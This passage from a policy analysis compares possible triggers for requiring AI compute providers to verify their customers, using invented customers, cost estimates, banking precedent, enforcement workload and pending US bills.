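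A state that wants to avoid the rule can set up a company with its headquarters elsewhere. The due diligence on indirect control is meant to find such companies, and it is more likely to catch one that suddenly wants 1,000 chips than one that wants eight. The rule cannot reach chips smuggled into China. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up there. As public evidence of smuggling, Nanos and colleagues point out that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, although some of that gap is ordinary servers that anyone may sell.

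The last row of the table covers chips that stay in the United States. They are never exported, so the rule doesn't apply to them. As Nanos and colleagues note, a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 chips in Japan could therefore rent them in Virginia. Commerce's dormant 2024 proposal would have required the provider there to identify the company, but not to refuse it.

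## Five ways to set the duty, compared by coverage and burden

A legislature that wanted providers to know their customers, and not only to keep computing power from China, could drop the November rule's test of where a customer is headquartered. It would then need another way to decide whom providers must verify. Some triggers for verification would miss most of the workloads that cause concern, and the only one that would cover nearly all of them would also require providers to verify nearly all their other customers.

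### Five triggers

Training compute was the original trigger for the duty. Egan and Heim wanted to set the threshold at the level of GPT-4, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have tied reporting to technical conditions that the department never published. A reasonable threshold to test is 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law for developers.

Commerce also proposed identity checks with no threshold, but only for accounts with a foreign owner. A version aimed at criminals or runaway agents would also have to cover Americans.

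A capacity threshold could use the November rule's figure of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, and apply it to customers of every nationality. The U.S. Congress has considered a much higher figure. Its *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined a "covered data center" partly by a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 133 times the speed the November limit allows, but it applies to a whole site rather than one customer's share.

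A threshold on accumulated chip-hours is a hypothetical option, although Egan and Heim proposed measuring usage from billing records in much the same way. A provider would add up a customer's usage across all workloads in any 12-month period and verify the customer when the total reached 100,000 H100-hours. An hour on a faster chip would count for more, in proportion to the chip's TPP. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a customer would reach the threshold by spending $250,000 in a year.

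The last option, also hypothetical, puts the duty on companies that sell managed fine-tuning or inference. The government would list models with worrying abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and anyone selling access to a listed model would have to verify buyers. Companies that rent out raw chips would have no duty. Caparelli Piochi's remedies also fall on companies that offer models as a service, but they concern reasoning budgets and safety tests rather than identity.

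### Six customers

Six invented customers show how much the choice matters. All of them rent raw chips from a provider within the law's reach.

A laboratory pretrains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes 40,000 H100s about four months. A software firm uses 10^24 operations to train an open-weight model with reinforcement learning, which takes 400 H100s two months. A hospital fine-tunes a small open-weight model for three chip-hours to summarize patients' notes. A person fine-tunes the same model for three chip-hours on the same type of chip to remove its safeguards. A start-up serves an open-weight model to the public from 1,000 H100s. An operator runs agents on a single server with eight B300s.

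| Customer | Training above 10^26 | Every account | Capacity above 12 million TPP | 100,000 H100-hours in a year | Sellers of listed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software firm | No | Yes | No | Yes, after 10 days | No, unless it uses a hosted service |
| Hospital | No | Yes | No | No | No, unless it uses a hosted service |
| Person removing safeguards | No | Yes | No | No | No, unless they use a hosted service |
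| Start-up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, after 4 days | The start-up must verify its own users |
| Operator of agents | No | Yes | No | Yes, after about 5 months | No, unless it uses a hosted service |

The laboratory is easy to catch, but the triggers differ in how early they take effect and how hard they are to evade. The laboratory would pass 100,000 chip-hours within two and a half hours of starting, but 10^26 operations only after two months. A sensible law would count the hours in the contract, so that the provider does the check before the work begins. If the laboratory divided its run equally among three providers, each would see less than 7 × 10^25 operations, and the run would not trigger the training threshold. The laboratory would need 53 providers to stay under the capacity threshold, and more than 1,100 accounts with different apparent owners to stay under the chip-hour threshold.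 A low threshold is therefore useful even if the law is aimed only at very large customers.

Selling access to listed models has nothing to do with the laboratory, which is making a model that isn't on any list yet.

The software firm's job needs about 570,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million, within the seven-figure budget of the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study. The job is a hundred times too small to reach the training threshold. The firm could finish in under a month with more than 758 chips, but it would then need a check under the capacity threshold. It can avoid that check by using fewer chips and taking two months. Only checking every customer or counting each customer's use cumulatively would prevent this.

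The start-up would never reach the training threshold, because running a model isn't training. Even if inference counted, 1,000 H100s would take six and a half years to reach 10^26 operations at the European Commission's rate. Both triggers based on rented hardware would cover the start-up quickly, but the provider would then learn only that it is a real company with a real owner. A duty on sellers of listed models would reach the start-up's users, who are more likely than the start-up to misuse the model.

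The agent operator uses less than 4 percent of the permitted capacity. A threshold based on total chip-hours would eventually apply to the operator, but a fraud or hacking campaign could end within a week, and a careful group would open a new account every few months to restart the count. To cover a customer using one B300 server within a week, the threshold would have to fall to about 5,000 H100-hours, or $12,500 of spending, which many university groups and small companies exceed.

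### The hospital and the person removing safeguards

These two customers' jobs use identical resources, so no trigger based on computation can separate them. Any threshold low enough to cover the person also covers the hospital.

Identity checks for every account cover both inference and fine-tuning, but a provider can't tell from a driver's license what a customer will use either service for or what their training examples contain. The checks might still deter some people, and they leave a record for investigators.

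That record is expensive if dangerous customers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 customers with jobs this small intends serious harm. At Commerce's estimate of $39 per check, the provider would spend $390,000 for each such customer, without knowing which of the 10,000 it was. If the proportion were one in 100, the cost would be $3,900 and the policy would look much better. The proportion matters more than the price of the check, and it is very hard to estimate, since many people remove safeguards out of curiosity or because refusals annoy them.

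A company that sells managed fine-tuning has a better chance of telling the two apart because it receives the training examples. A few hundred discharge summaries look nothing like a few hundred answers that comply with requests about explosives. But the company has to review the content to see that difference, because the identity check doesn't reveal it, and a customer can avoid both by renting a raw chip. This option therefore works best on people who don't know they can do that or don't care.

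### What a check would cost

Commerce's $39 figure is for staff time. An automated check of one person's identity document can cost much less. Stripe, the payments company, has charged $1.50 for one. Working out who controls a company with owners in several countries can take a specialist days, so $1,000 is a reasonable guess for a difficult case.

The number of checks is harder to estimate, but for most of the triggers the size of a provider's business limits it, because a fixed number of chips can serve only so many large customers. The table assumes a cloud with one million H100s, each rented for a full year at $2.50 an hour.

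| Trigger | Most customers it could cover | Cost at $39 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 | About 150 a year | $6,000 | $150,000 |
| Capacity above 12 million TPP | About 1,300 at any one time | $51,000 | $1.3 million |
| 100,000 H100-hours in a year | 87,600 a year | $3.4 million | $88 million |

Actual numbers should be far lower, because many large customers use much more than the minimum. Even the highest figure, $88 million, is 0.4 percent of the $21.9 billion the cloud would earn that year. The capacity figure could rise if customers changed over the course of the year, since renting 758 chips for one afternoon is enough to require a check. But that rental costs several thousand dollars, so a $39 check would add little.

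Checking every account has no such ceiling, because one chip can serve hundreds of customers in a year. A provider that opened between 100,000 and 1 million accounts would spend between $150,000 and $39 million on checks, depending on how much of the work it automated. A firmer estimate would require knowing how many people and companies rent AI chips from each provider and how their spending is distributed.

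Honest customers also fail identity checks, for instance because a company is too new to appear in a registry or a name is spelled differently on two documents. If between 1 and 5 percent of them failed, a provider checking 100,000 new accounts would turn away 1,000 to 5,000 honest customers. A provider checking 1,300 large accounts would have 13 to 65 failed checks, and its sales staff would have a strong incentive to resolve them. These rates are assumptions, and the rate could be much higher for foreign students or for start-ups in countries with poor company records.

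Delay depends mostly on whether the customer needs only a check or also a government license. A check that takes 20 minutes, or even several days, can be done during the weeks a large customer spends negotiating a contract. But a license could take longer than the software firm's entire job. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has up to 90 days to decide on an export license application or refer it to the president, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

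Any rule with fixed costs puts small providers at a disadvantage, because they have fewer customers to spread those costs over. Thresholds automatically give them some protection, because a provider with fewer than 758 H100s can't have a customer above the capacity threshold, and one with fewer than a dozen H100s can't have a customer above the chip-hour threshold. If the law covers every account, even a provider with three machines needs a verification program.

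A capacity threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made this objection to the AI Diffusion Rule, which let a seller supply a buyer with chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a lighter procedure. The association, which represents American chip makers, reported that the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. If a chip four times as fast replaced the H100, the November limit would allow about 190 chips instead of 758. The association's members have an interest in higher limits, but the arithmetic is right. A capacity threshold therefore needs to be raised regularly to avoid covering more ordinary customers, while a training threshold needs to be lowered regularly because the models that fall below it become more capable each year.

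### The experience of banks

Banks have verified customers for decades, so their costs are a useful guide. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 US banks and found that their direct costs of complying with the main anti-money-laundering law in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. The three smallest banks spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1 percent. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the compliance cost, and reporting suspicious and other transactions accounted for 28 percent.

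A compute provider that only has to check identities and keep records would avoid the second of those expenses. It would also have less to examine than a bank, which sees every payment and has to decide whether it looks normal.

People disagree about how much banks' efforts achieve. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money passing through the financial system. By that measure, verification barely hinders criminals. But a GAO survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies found that about 72 percent had used banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. These findings are compatible, because the system stops very little money but often helps investigators who already have a suspect.

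The second finding is encouraging for compute providers, but the investigators used reports that banks had already sent to the government. A provider that only keeps records gives investigators no information until they know to ask that provider.

Front companies are another weakness that banking has not solved. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up a company for them. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it didn't ask for any identity document. A compute provider could confirm that such a company's papers are genuine and still not know who is behind it. This matters most for the operator of agents, whose rental is too small to raise questions about money.

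### Checking once or watching continuously

A check when the account opens imposes little burden but goes out of date. The customer can sell the company, lend out the password or switch from running a website to running a thousand agents. A provider can catch most of these changes by repeating the check when something important changes, such as the owner or the amount of capacity rented. The billing system already records capacity, and the rules can require the customer to declare a new owner.

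A capacity or chip-hour threshold needs only that kind of metering. A training threshold is the narrowest trigger on paper, but it can be the most intrusive because the provider may also have to monitor the hardware continuously for signs of training and investigate alarms. If staff spent 20 minutes on one alarm per customer per month, the cost at Commerce's rate would be $468 per customer a year, twelve times the cost of the original check.

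A provider could reduce that burden by monitoring only customers above a size limit, as Heim and colleagues proposed. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) suggests a similar approach for Chinese renters. Organizations on the Entity List and their affiliates would face strict checks, and a renter that exceeded a compute threshold would be audited. This seems about right for the laboratory and the start-up, but the hospital and the agents' operator would never be audited.

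### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer that doesn't want to identify itself can look for a provider that doesn't require it. This is the most common objection to cloud controls, and writers usually make it about China. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relays Charles Mok's argument that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in other countries toward Chinese technology. Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud could gain those customers. Tan adds that the cost of vetting users could lead foreign data centers to buy fewer American chips. That would be a considerable loss in Southeast Asia, where the market for renting data center space should grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years.

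The strength of this objection depends on how much computing the customer needs. According to Tan, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Few other companies could supply that many on short notice. Tan also reports that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of domestic AI chips available for export. Until the shortage ends, a very large customer has few places to go, while someone who needs one server has hundreds.

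Most of the objection also concerns refusing customers, not identifying them. A French company that can rent 1,000 chips after showing its registration papers has little reason to move its work to another continent. Tan adds that keeping foreign customers helps US intelligence agencies, which can obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Requiring providers to verify customers, but not to refuse them, would preserve this source and make it more useful. Chinese companies probably know about this access, and Tan thinks it is one reason they prefer to rent in third countries.

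A customer can also buy hardware instead of renting it. The largest developers already own a great deal, and a laboratory that trains on its own 40,000 chips is outside every trigger that depends on renting. A duty on developers makes more sense for such a laboratory than a duty on clouds. The server with eight B300s costs about $630,000 a year to rent at Runpod's price, so an operator who wants one for several years may prefer to own it. The seller would then know who bought it, but no provider could cut off the buyer's access by closing an account.

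Customer verification is harder to require on decentralized marketplaces. On services such as Akash, the owners of scattered machines rent them to strangers, who can pay in cryptocurrency. A law could require the company behind a marketplace to verify users, but some marketplaces run on software that no company fully controls, and an individual renting out a spare gaming card is unlikely to check customers' identities. These services suit the three-hour job well but are much less suitable for the laboratory, which needs fast links between its chips. Serving a model falls in between, since a large model still needs a whole server.

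Displacement does the most damage to checks on every account, because the customers those checks add, beyond the ones a threshold would cover, are the small ones who can most easily leave for another provider. Some would still stay, out of habit or because they want a reliable service, and a criminal forced onto a slow or untrustworthy provider is worse off. These benefits are hard to weigh against the burden of checking everyone who stays.

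### Who would enforce it

If nobody inspects compliance, the duty depends on the good faith of the companies with the most to gain from ignoring it. In the United States, inspection would probably fall to the Commerce Department. Tan cites GAO assessments that the department's export-control bureau, BIS, is stretched thin even in policing hardware exports. In 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the resources to carry out the AI Diffusion Rule while the government was cutting staff.

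The inspection workload would depend more on the number of providers than on the number of customers, because inspectors would examine each provider's procedures and a sample of its files. Commerce's estimates of the number of US providers ranged from 25 to 1,837. If each inspection took five working days a year, 25 providers would occupy one inspector for about half the year, and 1,837 would occupy about 42 inspectors full time. Foreign providers and appeals would add to the workload. A capacity threshold would limit it by covering only providers with hundreds of advanced chips.

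The type of duty also affects the workload. Licensing takes a lot of staff time because officials from Defense, Energy and State review applications with BIS, and a disagreement can go up through several committees to the president. Reporting requires staff to read the reports. Recordkeeping avoids both tasks because providers hold the records until an investigator asks for them, and a large fine for missing records would give providers a reason to keep them even if inspections were rare. Fines would be less effective against a small foreign reseller with no American assets. The US government's main leverage over such a company is control of the company's chip supply, which the November rule uses.

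### The bills before Congress

The three major proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026 were all about developers, and none appears to require compute providers to verify customers.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definitions cover three sizes of developer and the independent organizations that would assess the largest ones, but not cloud companies, data centers or anyone else who rents out chips.

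The money tests in that text are nearly as important as the computation test. A developer has to publish a safety framework only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Among the six invented customers, only the laboratory comes close to meeting these tests, and its chip bill of about $285 million wouldn't meet the spending test by itself. The tests also exempt the hospital if it fine-tunes a model that was already above 10^26 operations.

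A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and registrations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This official could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even though training keeps getting more efficient. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a complaint that would also apply to a verification duty, because someone would have to administer it.

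Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with two other bills and call it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on compute providers in any of the three bills. The outline of the SAFE AI Act that its sponsors published on November 19 describes duties for "frontier labs" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

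California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required data centers to monitor customers who might be training foundation models and to be ready to shut those models down quickly. In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), ITIF objected that the bill's requirements as a whole would seriously hinder AI development in the state.

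A developer knows far more about its model than the company that owns the chips, which is a good reason to leave providers out of these bills. But a regulator who hears only from developers won't know about one that fails to register, while a provider renting 40,000 chips to that developer would know it had a large customer.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government another reason to want providers' records. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". To check a limit on computing power, the most obvious input, the center would want figures from a source other than the developer. For rented chips, the provider's billing records already contain them. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's text when they released the outline,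 so they could still add a duty to keep those records.
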